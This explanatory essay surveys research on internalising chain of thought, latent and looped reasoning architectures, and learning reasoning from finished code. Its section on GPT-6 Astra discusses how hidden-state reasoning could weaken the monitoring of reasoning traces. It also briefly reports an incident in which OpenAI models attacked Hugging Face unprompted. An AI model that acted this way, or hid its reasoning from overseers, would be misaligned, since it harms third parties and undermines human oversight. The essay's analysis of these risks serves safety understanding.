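Partial results remove this obstacle by splitting the problem into parts that are each easy to learn. If the training examples also show the parity of the first two relevant bits, the model only has to find the right pair of positions among 435. The next partial result adds one position, for which there are 28 candidates, and so on.

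*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a neural network can learn the task this way in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with the string's length. There is no such guarantee for training on answers alone. Kim and Suzuki prove a stronger contrast for transformers in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). A one-layer model can learn parity in one parameter update if training supplies the correct earlier results at every step. Without partial results, any gradient-based method with limited precision needs a great many updates.

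The obstacle comes from the training method. Gradient descent on answers alone is very unlikely to find the solution to parity, even though a network can easily represent it. Ordinary linear algebra can find the 16 positions from a little over 30 examples, if the examples contain no errors.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) extends the idea to other tasks with a measure called globality, which is roughly how many parts of the input a model must consider together to get any hint of the answer. When globality is high, transformers trained from scratch fail to learn the task. Giving them room to write intermediate steps doesn't help unless training also shows them what to write. Even training on detailed steps can generalise badly to unfamiliar inputs, so the paper introduces a format in which each step builds on the state reached in the previous one.

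Two later papers prove that a model can learn parity from partial results and then compute it without writing them out. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the written reasoning combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one result remains. Training hides one round of pairing at a time, and the model learns to compute each hidden round in one of its layers. With 30 bits, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy after four training stages.

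Huang and colleagues' proof depends on help that real models don't get. They fixed in advance which layer handles which level of the tree, and they replaced the hidden results with blanks, which act as filler tokens. The proof in *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-layer model with a built-in function for telling odd from even. Both papers establish that a model can need the steps during training and not afterwards, but neither shows how often this happens in ordinary language models.

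### Learning from the model's own reasoning

Stepwise internalisation needs a supply of worked steps. System 2 distillation, named after psychology's term for slow, deliberate thinking, is simpler and doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. A model answers each question several times using a slow method that generates intermediate text. If enough of the answers agree, the developer discards the intermediate text and trains the same model to give the majority answer directly.

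Its developers tested it in 2024 on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's accuracy at joining the last letters of two or more words rose from 30% to 98%, compared with 44.5% using the slow method. Training on the model's own quick answers had already raised accuracy to 69.5%, so much of the gain came from practice. On a puzzle about coin flips, distillation raised accuracy from 56% to 76%, close to the slow method's 77%. The distilled model also learned to judge which of two chatbot replies was better in only four tokens of output, and it agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did.

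After distillation, the model still did poorly on GSM8K without writing out its steps. Only 57% of the majority answers used for training were right, which probably contributed. But the tasks where distillation worked needed little sequential calculation, and much of the slow method's benefit came from rephrasing the question or ignoring misleading remarks in it. A model can learn to do both without learning to do a long calculation in one pass.

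Results for newer models are similar. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to imitate copies of themselves that could see part or all of a finished trace. Qwen3-4B, trained with the whole trace hidden from it, scored 92% on GSM8K, compared with 94% for the original model with a trace and 86% without one. It used about an eighth as many tokens as the original did with a trace. But it still wrote a short solution of nearly 300 tokens, so this was not a forced answer.

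The other task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Share of the trace hidden in training | Accuracy on familiar networks | Accuracy on networks needing six colours | Tokens written on familiar networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 46.7% | 6,369 |
| 30% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 4,112 |
| 70% | 97.5% | 79.5% | 3,274 |
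| All | 11.5% | 10.5% | About 70 |

Hiding most of the trace helped, but hiding all of it made the model perform far worse. The untrained model scored 29% on the familiar networks with its trace off. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalisation isn't feasible for this task, but when they trained the model directly on questions and finished solutions, it got 88.7% of the familiar networks right in about 68 tokens. It had learned to answer one kind of problem quickly, but not a method that carried over to harder ones. Its accuracy fell to 11.4% on networks needing six colours, and it could no longer solve any GSM8K problems.

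For some tasks, training may not need written steps. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to predict what a shopper on Amazon would choose next. During training, the model ran its hidden state through its layers two more times, and each time it had to predict the first part of the code for the right product. Su and colleagues then dropped the extra passes. The model answered 18.3 times as fast as a version that wrote out its reasoning, and its ten suggestions included the right product 4% to 5% more often.

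That gain is relative. On beauty products, the share of shoppers whose list contained the right item rose from 6.25% to 6.56%, or about three more shoppers per thousand. A starting model that had never learned from written reasoning also reached 6.56%. Written reasoning was of little use here anyway, since the version that used it did slightly worse than an older recommender that isn't a language model. Predicting a purchase depends mostly on recognising patterns in what people buy, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems with many steps that depend on each other.

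### Unfamiliar inputs and long procedures

Skipping steps can make a model less reliable on inputs unlike those in its training. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to add as many as 25 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, and to track rearrangements of three objects. Training on answers alone failed, but models trained with written steps learned the tasks and also handled sequences with unusually high or low totals. Removing the steps during training (internalisation) often produced a model that solved more than 95% of ordinary problems in one pass, but much less often one that also did well on the unusual sequences. In the runs they followed closely, accuracy on these sequences fell gradually as they removed more of the steps.

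They also found that widening the layers helped more than adding layers, and that a single layer was sometimes enough. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues saw inside the multiplication network. Training seems to replace the written procedure with a parallel shortcut, which may work only on the kinds of input the model learned it from.

A developer might not have to choose between a model that answers directly and one that writes out all its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues mixed traces of every length in the same training run, and the model learned to do both, depending on a hint about the length of the answer. Such a model could write out its steps only for unfamiliar problems, if it could identify them.

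The fully internalised procedures were short. Even the trace for nine-digit multiplication had only 246 tokens, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 27,000 per task. Most of the procedures also have a shallow parallel solution, since constant-depth circuits can multiply, compute parity and track three objects. Success on these tasks is therefore compatible with the argument that some problems need many steps in sequence. Tracking the five cups would be a better test, because it probably has no constant-depth shortcut.

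Deleting a trace of that length eight tokens at a time would take about 3,400 passes through the training data. Halving it repeatedly, as Huang and colleagues do, would take only about 15 stages. A better schedule could therefore solve the problem of training time, but it couldn't give the network more serial depth.

A 12-layer model learned to multiply without writing out hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which fairly supports the view that written reasoning is a crutch. But the model learned from those written tokens first. Large models that can now multiply four-digit numbers when forced to answer directly may have done the same, because their training text almost certainly included worked arithmetic. Their correct answers therefore don't show whether they could have learned to multiply from answers alone.

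Developers could also repeat the process, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its own search. A model would solve problems with a trace, learn to answer some of them directly, and then use its stronger single pass to write traces for harder problems. Its direct answers would improve with every round, but it would still need written reasoning to produce the next round's training data.

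## Reasoning in hidden states instead of words

Internalisation shortens the sequence of steps that a model has to write. In latent reasoning, the main alternative to written reasoning, the model still works through a sequence of steps but passes its intermediate results to itself as lists of numbers instead of words. If this worked as well as text on hard problems, it would satisfy the argument from serial depth, which requires a sequence of steps but doesn't require them to be in words.

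Its advocates think that text wastes computation. A model spends nearly the same amount on every token, but most words in a trace only keep the sentences fluent, while a few depend on difficult planning. Researchers have tried three kinds of design, which differ in what the model sends back and in whether it still writes:

| Design | What goes back | Where it enters | When the model writes a token |
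|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The last layer's numbers | First layer, at the next position in the text | Only after the hidden steps end |
| Looped transformer | Numbers from the end of a block of layers | Start of the same block, at the same position | After the last loop |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, Recycler | The last layer's numbers, combined with the chosen token | First layer, at the next position | At every step |

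### Replacing written steps with hidden ones

After an ordinary language model produces a token, it looks up that token's list of numbers, called its embedding, and uses it as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method with a latent mode that skips this lookup and uses the numbers from the model's last layer directly as the next input. One special token switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to writing.

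A model trained only on text has never received hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. To teach this, Hao and colleagues adapted Deng and colleagues' method of stepwise internalisation. They first trained the model on full written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden steps, then the first two, and so on until no written steps were left. For GSM8K word problems, they replaced each written step with two hidden ones, up to a total of six hidden steps.

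They tested Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they devised. Each puzzle lists facts about invented categories, for example that every grimpus is a rorpus, and the model has to find a chain of facts that leads to the answer. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps, also used when answering | 42.9 | 77.5 |
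| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with filler tokens in place of hidden steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the written steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Hidden steps from the start, with no written solutions | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut is best known for its score on ProsQA. The model that wrote out its steps often chose a wrong chain early, then stated a link that didn't exist to get off it. Hao and colleagues think that a hidden step can keep several chains open at once. In one puzzle, the most likely next category after the first hidden step had a probability of only 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category it could reach only through one that had been less likely after the first step.

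But the last rows of the table count against this explanation, because a model that went through the same stages with no hidden steps scored 95.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from internalisation. Hidden steps did help on GSM8K, where they scored ten points higher than filler tokens but nine points lower than written steps.

Coconut used less computation in that comparison, about 8 passes through the layers per GSM8K problem, compared with 25 for written steps. A hidden step takes one pass, as a written token does. When Hao and colleagues shortened the written solutions by having the model do part of the reasoning internally, accuracy dropped quickly, so hidden steps were better when the number of passes was small. Coconut's accuracy rose as they went from no hidden steps per written step to one and then two, but they did not show that adding more would make it as accurate as full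 written reasoning.

Coconut has done worse with larger models. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with it, and the model scored 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 83.8% after ordinary training on written solutions.

### Whether the hidden steps do real work

Zou and colleagues' own design lets a model alternate between hidden steps and text. The model needs text to run programs and search the web. A small added network converts each hidden state into something closer to a token's embedding before the model reads it back. They built versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and compared them with agents trained by reinforcement learning, on the same budget, to reason entirely in text.

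The 14-billion-parameter version scored 43.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 42.1% for the better of the two text agents, and 88.2% on MATH-500, compared with 87.4%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The gains were larger on tasks that involve searching, such as WebWalker, which tests finding information on websites (49.5% compared with 40.5%). The hybrid agents also took up to 54% fewer steps, including hidden steps.

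To find out whether the hidden steps mattered, Zou and colleagues tampered with them while the model worked on MATH-500:

| Change to the hidden steps | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Each replaced by its nearest token | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Order shuffled within each stretch | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| All replaced by their average | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Taken from a different problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
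| Replaced by random tokens | 41.2% | 44.6% |

The model clearly used the content of its hidden steps, since replacing them with steps from another problem cut its accuracy almost in half. But accuracy fell only one or two points when the researchers swapped each hidden step for an ordinary token, so any information in the steps beyond the identity of a word helped very little. This is unsurprising, because training rewarded each hidden step for resembling the embedding of the word it replaced. The test suggests that the model was mostly reasoning in terse wording that it didn't write out, although Zou and colleagues present it as thinking beyond language. That terseness may explain more of the saving in steps than the use of hidden states does.

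*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied similar interventions to Coconut and to CODI, a method that trains a model's hidden states to match those of a teacher that writes its reasoning. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B. Different steps did different jobs, and a step could influence a much later one without acting through the steps in between. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that giving a model more hidden steps does not simply make it deeper. If so, the number of hidden steps overstates how much sequential reasoning the model does in them.

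### Repeating layers within one token

A looped transformer does its extra work before it outputs a token. A model with layers A, B and C would ordinarily run each layer once per token. If it loops twice, it runs A, B, C, A, B, C before outputting the token. The second round uses the same parameters, so the model gets deeper without getting larger. It still has to run every extra layer, so looping saves parameter memory but not computation.

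| Model | Parameters | Loops | Ordinary model with similar computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | About 50 billion |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 | About 10 billion |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, of which 2 billion active | 2 | About 4 billion active |

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model called Huginn on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, four layers run in a loop, and two layers produce the output, so a run with 32 loops passes through 132 layers. On every loop, the four layers receive their previous result and the original input, which keeps the process tied to the question. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose how many to run.

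Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. Easier tasks needed fewer loops. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, eight loops were enough to nearly reach its best score. At an early stage of training, Huginn scored 9% on GSM8K, while an otherwise identical model that ran the same layers only once scored 2%.

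That twin used far less computation, so the comparison shows that loops help but not that they are worth the extra computation. OLMo-2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, allows a rough check. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by the number of training tokens gives about the same total computation for Huginn and OLMo-2, and OLMo-2 scored about 67% on GSM8K. However, OLMo-2 had better training data, and Huginn was a first attempt on a limited budget.

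In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built loops into training on a much larger scale, with 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop up to four times. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate calculates the probability of stopping at that point if the model hasn't already stopped. If this is 20% after the first loop and 50% after the second, the total probability of having stopped by the second loop is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. A model set to stop once the total reaches 50% would therefore stop after the second loop.

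The Ouro models matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Controlled experiments suggested that this was because looping made a model much better at combining facts. It did not let the model store more of them, as capacity stayed at about two bits per parameter. This fits the two-hop questions discussed earlier, where a model may retrieve the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second. A loop gives it another pass through the layers that hold the facts.

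Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Loop the Loopies!* that a model looped four times should be compared with an ordinary model about four times its size, because the two use about the same amount of computation. By this standard, the larger Ouro model should be compared with one of 10.4 billion parameters. Their own model, Loopie, runs each layer twice before moving to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, after 800 billion tokens of training. Loopie pulled ahead after about 600 billion tokens.

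Gao and colleagues matched the two models by training time on the same hardware. Loopie used about 42% more arithmetic operations per token. It kept pace because it stored fewer layers, which freed memory and let each chip process more text at once. That is a saving for developers, who pay for hardware by the hour, but it doesn't show that a loop achieves more per operation. The eight benchmarks also mainly tested general knowledge and common sense, where written reasoning adds little.

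Gao and colleagues chose two loops because each additional loop brought less benefit compared with adding separate layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every loop delays the next token, and that the memory needed to store earlier text normally grows in proportion to the number of loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a method for using more than two loops, but tests it only on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

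None of these models replaces written reasoning. Huginn got its best GSM8K scores when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to imitate. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on written reasoning to produce its "Thinking" versions. Loopie's design is a more efficient way to build a model that reasons in text. The model learned by reinforcement learning to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens, and it scored 92.1% on the 2024 AIME that way. Running each of its 27 layers twice gives 54 layers per pass, only slightly more than the 48 in the ordinary model it was compared with.

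### Sending hidden states along with the text

In an ordinary transformer, a result from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only as a written token. The newest designs still write every token as usual, but add a second way for results to return. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the last layer's output with the embedding of the token just chosen, and uses the combination as the next input. The token controls how much of each number in that output gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to write a token.

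They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Because some of the training text went through the model several times, the most thorough run on 400 billion tokens used as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion. After further training to follow instructions, the scores were as follows, in percent (one attempt per problem in mathematics, three in programming):

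| Benchmark | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, channel off | Full-bandwidth, channel on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 |

On mathematics, the extra channel helped at least as much as the additional training of the trillion-token model, which used two thirds more computation, but on programming it helped less. All the models wrote out their work, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from written solutions.

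If a model does part of its reasoning in hidden states, it should write less text. Wang and colleagues' models did so on MATH-500 before they were trained to follow instructions. The text shortened less after that training, and when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that training examples written by ordinary models taught theirs to spell everything out again. They suggest training the model on its own solutions, but have not tested this.

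ByteDance's *Recycler* (25 October 2026) takes nearly the same approach, using a small adapter to feed both the chosen token and the previous hidden state into the next step. The idea came from a component that some models use to predict several tokens ahead, which receives hidden states as well as tokens. That component had about 2% of the main model's parameters but predicted text about as well as a separate model a quarter of the main model's size. ByteDance reports that Recycler beat models with two to three times as many parameters, with the clearest gains in reasoning and mathematics. It worked best when present from the start of training but still helped when added later. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) feeds back still more information by letting the model reuse the outputs of individual parts of its layers as well as the final state.

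Wang and colleagues note that their design doesn't make the process of writing an answer deeper, because an ordinary model also runs all its layers once per token. But in their design, results no longer have to pass through a word. The hidden channel counts as unreadable under the earlier definition of opaque serial depth, however much text the model writes beside it, so the longest unreadable computation could grow with every token. In this respect, these models differ more from ordinary ones than Loopie does, even though they look the most like ordinary ones to a user.

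### What loops and traces can compute

The proof mentioned earlier shows that latent reasoning in looped transformers is at least as powerful as written reasoning for computations that involve no randomness. Xu and Sato's *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) shows that loops can also be much faster. Its looped model updates a fixed number of positions at the same time, so it can work through a computation level by level, and the number of loops depends on the number of levels. A written trace produces one result at a time, so its length depends on the total number of operations. For a circuit with a million gates in 20 levels, the construction of Li and colleagues needs about a million tokens, while a looped model would need a number of loops proportional to the 20 levels, provided its internal state had room for all the results.

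Written traces have an advantage on problems where random choices help. Each token is chosen partly at random, and later tokens build on that choice. This lets a model sample from a large set of possible solutions or estimate how many there are, and for some problems the only known efficient methods rely on random choices. The looped model in the comparison makes no random choices between loops. It could use random numbers if someone supplied them, so the limitation comes from the usual design, not from hidden states themselves.

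A written trace also adds a new position for each result, which the model can consult at any later step. A looped model reuses the positions it already has, so on a problem with thousands of intermediate results, it may run out of space to store them before the number of loops becomes a limit. Every large looped model so far combines looping with a written trace.

### Why text has been hard to displace

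Training on text is fast because the whole text already exists, so a model can process a thousand-token worked solution in one pass, predicting each token from the ones before it. But a model has to compute hidden steps one after another. Coconut needs six sequential passes to train on an example with five hidden steps. A hidden trace as long as GPT-6 Astra's written ones would need about 27,000 passes.

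Wang and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty. They run the entire text through the model once, shift the hidden states one position to the right, and run the text through again with those states as additional input. Each run handles all positions in parallel. Two or three runs were enough, and they were needed only in the last quarter of training. Looped models avoid the difficulty altogether because each loop also handles all positions in parallel. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that the difficulty matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce its answers step by step anyway.

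Reasoning in hidden states is difficult to train with reinforcement learning, which works by making the tokens from successful attempts more likely. The same input always produces the same hidden state, so the method has no alternatives to compare and no probability to adjust. Some researchers therefore used random blends of word embeddings instead.

Zou and colleagues reply that the written tokens provide enough randomness. Each hidden step is completely determined by what came before it, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its written tokens. If an attempt contains three such tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36, no matter how many hidden steps lie between them. During training, the researchers replay the recorded hidden steps and adjust only the probabilities of the text. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*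 (2026) also reports training a Coconut-type model by reinforcement learning, and ByteDance includes reinforcement learning in Recycler's training. The objection is therefore no longer a barrier. But the replay method changes the hidden steps only indirectly, through the parameters that also produce the text, and the model can explore different approaches only where it writes.

Written reasoning also benefits more from pretraining. Models begin with trillions of tokens of human writing, in which words already stand for useful intermediate results. Hidden steps start with no meaning, which makes them harder to learn. When trained without written solutions, for example, Coconut scored lower on GSM8K than a model trained on answers alone. Hao and colleagues accept that models still need written reasoning to guide them. They add that their method doesn't force a hidden step to copy the words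 it replaces, so the model could in principle learn better steps than the written ones.

Geiping and colleagues counter that a model that writes long traces needs special training on worked solutions, while a looped model can learn to use its loops from ordinary text. Their results and Ouro's support this for looped models. The argument is weaker for designs that replace the written trace, since both Coconut and the hybrid agents learned from written traces first.

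Words also keep small errors from building up, as Nye and colleagues argued for scratchpads, because each written token is a definite choice, while hidden numbers can drift. In Huginn's first training run, the model ended up with the same hidden state for every token, and in the second it learned to ignore its loops. Wang and colleagues' model became unstable when it went beyond the number of runs it had trained on. After they gave 3% of the training text a third run, it remained stable for hundreds of tokens. So drift can be fixed in a small model, but nobody has reported a hidden trace that goes without drifting for as long as the written traces of leading models.

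### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the approach to that of Geiping and colleagues and said that OpenAI had limited its use to keep the reasoning readable.

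The report alarmed safety researchers, whose reactions Kahn (2026) collected for Fortune in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on reasoning traces to reconstruct an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Others were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, warned that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard.

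Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He said the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that monitoring of traces is fragile and getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He added that OpenAI is working to strengthen this monitoring.

That statement limits Astra's depth, but Pachocki did not say in it whether the model loops. According to Kahn's article, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would imply that there is some. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then run up to 200, using 200 separate layers, 50 layers looped four times, or a loop in only part of the model. The forum post's guess of three or four loops is an inference from Pachocki's limit, not a leak. Looping is plausible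 because it is a known way to get more from a given number of parameters, but OpenAI has not published the architecture.

Huginn, Ouro and Loopie loop before each token and can write as many tokens of reasoning as any other model. Astra is still a reasoning model and writes long traces. Kahn's description of a looped model as one whose only readable output is the final answer doesn't fit any of the four. A model with 32 layers looped twice runs no more hidden steps between tokens than one with 64 layers. Kahn's article also cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but Ouro and Loopie mainly saved parameters and memory.

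Better training data and methods could explain Astra's strength and its shorter traces even if its reasoning hasn't moved into loops, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct in writing. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and links this mainly to shorter and less informative traces, but it doesn't establish that the architecture is the cause.

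A factor of two could still matter, because in Redwood Research's experiments with open models, the length of task a model could do without writing doubled with only about 1.3 times as many layers. According to the forum post, other differences between the models affected this figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Pachocki's statement doesn't address Greenblatt's concern that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and could easily increase it. Huginn shows that this is possible in principle, as it could run 64 loops after training with an average of 32. But other looped models become unreliable beyond the number of loops they trained with, and the largest ones have used fewer loops over time, from 32 to four to two. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that trend holds at their scale.

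Leading models still write out their reasoning, but this is not by itself evidence that they have to. Developers can read written reasoning to check what their models are doing, which is a reason to keep it even if hidden reasoning performed just as well.

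## What finished text and code can teach

Stepwise internalisation and most methods of latent reasoning begin with worked steps, so a model has to learn to reason in steps from somewhere. Much of its training text shows only results. A published program, for example, contains a solution but rarely the thinking that led to it. Some programmers conclude that code collected from the web can't teach deep reasoning, and that developers will have to give models records of how people think.

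### The argument from missing thoughts

Suppose an online shop charges its customers' cards with this program:

```python
def charge(order):
    for wait in (1, 2, 4):
        try:
            return bank.pay(order.total, key=order.id)
        except Timeout:
            sleep(wait)
    queue.add(order)
```

The program requests a payment from the bank. If the bank doesn't respond in time, the program waits one second and tries again, with longer waits after the second and third attempts. If all three fail, it puts the order in a queue for later.

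The file doesn't include the reasons for the decisions in these seven lines. When the bank doesn't answer, the shop can't tell whether the payment went through, so a second request might charge the customer twice. The programmer therefore sends the order number as a key, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. The waits get longer to avoid sending too many requests to a bank that is already struggling. The programmer may have set the limit at three attempts because the customer is waiting at a screen, or because an earlier version with ten attempts caused complaints.

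A model that has read thousands of similar loops can easily write another. But if it used this one with a bank that ignores the key, some customers would pay twice. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Code is the product of thought.
2. The file leaves the thought out.
3. A model that trains on finished code learns common patterns but not the reasons for them, so it can't tell when a pattern applies.
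4. Nobody can recover the missing thought from the code.
5. To reason about large projects, a model therefore needs records of human reasoning about them.

Few people would dispute that code is the product of thought. The premise that this thought is missing is only partly true, because comments, bug reports and forum answers preserve some of it. The other two premises and the conclusion are easier to test.

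### Code in the training data

Training on finished code can improve a model's reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it teaches more than how code looks. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by training 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. One of the smaller models was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of text with a little code mixed in, and it scored 8.8% higher on a set of natural-language reasoning tests. A model that started on equal parts of code and text gained 8.2% and did much better on general knowledge. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 40% to 43.3%.

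Too much code in the training data hurt performance. Among models trained from scratch on a fixed mixture, the one trained on 25% code was best at reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained on no code. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower. General knowledge got worse as the share of code rose.

The kind of code also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues took a model trained only on code from the web and replaced 15% of its training data with bug reports, forum threads and programming notebooks, its reasoning score rose by 6.3%. This gives some support to the argument about missing thoughts, because such material explains more than bare source files do, but it also contains more ordinary English, which may also have helped. Replacing 10% of the web code with formally verified programming problems raised the score by 9%, so the quality of the code matters too.

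The reasoning tests included completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, which don't require long chains of steps. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) show in more detail where code helps in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models with 374 million parameters on different shares of code. In one series they replaced text with code, and in another they added code to a fixed amount of text.

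Training on code helped when the answer had a formal structure. One task was to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation, including sentences that combined words and grammar in ways the model had not seen. On the hardest examples in a simplified notation, the trend lines implied a gain of about 15 points between training on no code and training on only code. Code also improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, but when code replaced text in the training data, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

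Adding code to the training data hurt performance on general knowledge, on finding the shared meaning of word parts and on turning active sentences into passive ones. On the active-to-passive task, models with added code did worse than models trained on the same total amount of text. Petty and colleagues suspect that code weakens tendencies a model needs for language. The two sets of experiments show that training on finished code can help small models with other tasks, mostly formal ones, but don't show what the models learned from it.

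In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents behind particular answers. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions. The researchers then took 5 million documents from the models' training data and estimated how much the probability of each answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training.

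The models relied on different kinds of document for the two kinds of question. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Other documents in the sample did contain the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but they had little influence.

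The influential documents for the mathematical questions often described a method. Each time the larger model calculated the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included some that gave the formula or implemented it in code. One was a JavaScript function that computes (*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>) / (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) for any two points. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for the others, even though the questions used different numbers.

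This is good evidence against the idea that models take only surface patterns from finished code. The JavaScript function contains no account of its author's thinking, yet it helped the model carry out the same procedure on new numbers. But the mathematics was very easy, and the sample covered only a small part of the training data. More influential documents may lie outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. Explanations probably matter as well, because Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's questions, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as chance would predict.

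### Running a program from its source code

A stricter test is whether a model can carry out a program it has only read. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) generated two groups of short arithmetic programs with invented names. They trained models on the source code of both groups, but included worked inputs and outputs for only one. They then tested the models by naming a program from the other group, giving an input and asking for the output.

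Models could do this to some extent. Accuracy rose with model size and fell with program length. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters could sometimes give the output directly, but were more reliable when they wrote out each step. A model with 1 billion parameters could hardly do it at all without writing out the steps. Training on source code worked far better than training on equivalent English descriptions, possibly because these models had already read so much code.

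Cook and colleagues also invented three ciphers. One moves each letter forward by a fixed number plus its position in the text. With a shift of 3, and positions counted from zero, CAB becomes FEG. They trained GPT-4o first on ordinary programming problems with worked examples, then on the ciphers' source code. Its accuracy at encrypting text rose from zero to a reasonable level.

Another copy of GPT-4o learned the ciphers from worked examples of encryption, most of them with shifts close to 13. On its best shifts it was more accurate than the first copy, but its accuracy varied much more between shifts. The first copy had learned a general rule from the source code, while the second had learned mainly the cases its examples covered.

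The experiments have limits. Each used a single training run, and the models already knew Python and needed worked runs of other programs before they could use source code alone. A model that knows what a program does may still not know when to use it, which is the harder part of the argument about missing thoughts.

Still, you can often find out why a program has a particular line by knowing what the program does. A model that can follow the shop's program could work out that, without the key, if the bank took the payment but responded late, the program would request the payment again and the customer would pay twice.

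### Recovering the missing thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of inference into a training method in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They regard a finished text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They split mathematical web pages into pieces of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini to write down the background knowledge and reasoning behind each piece. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages and the inferred thoughts together.

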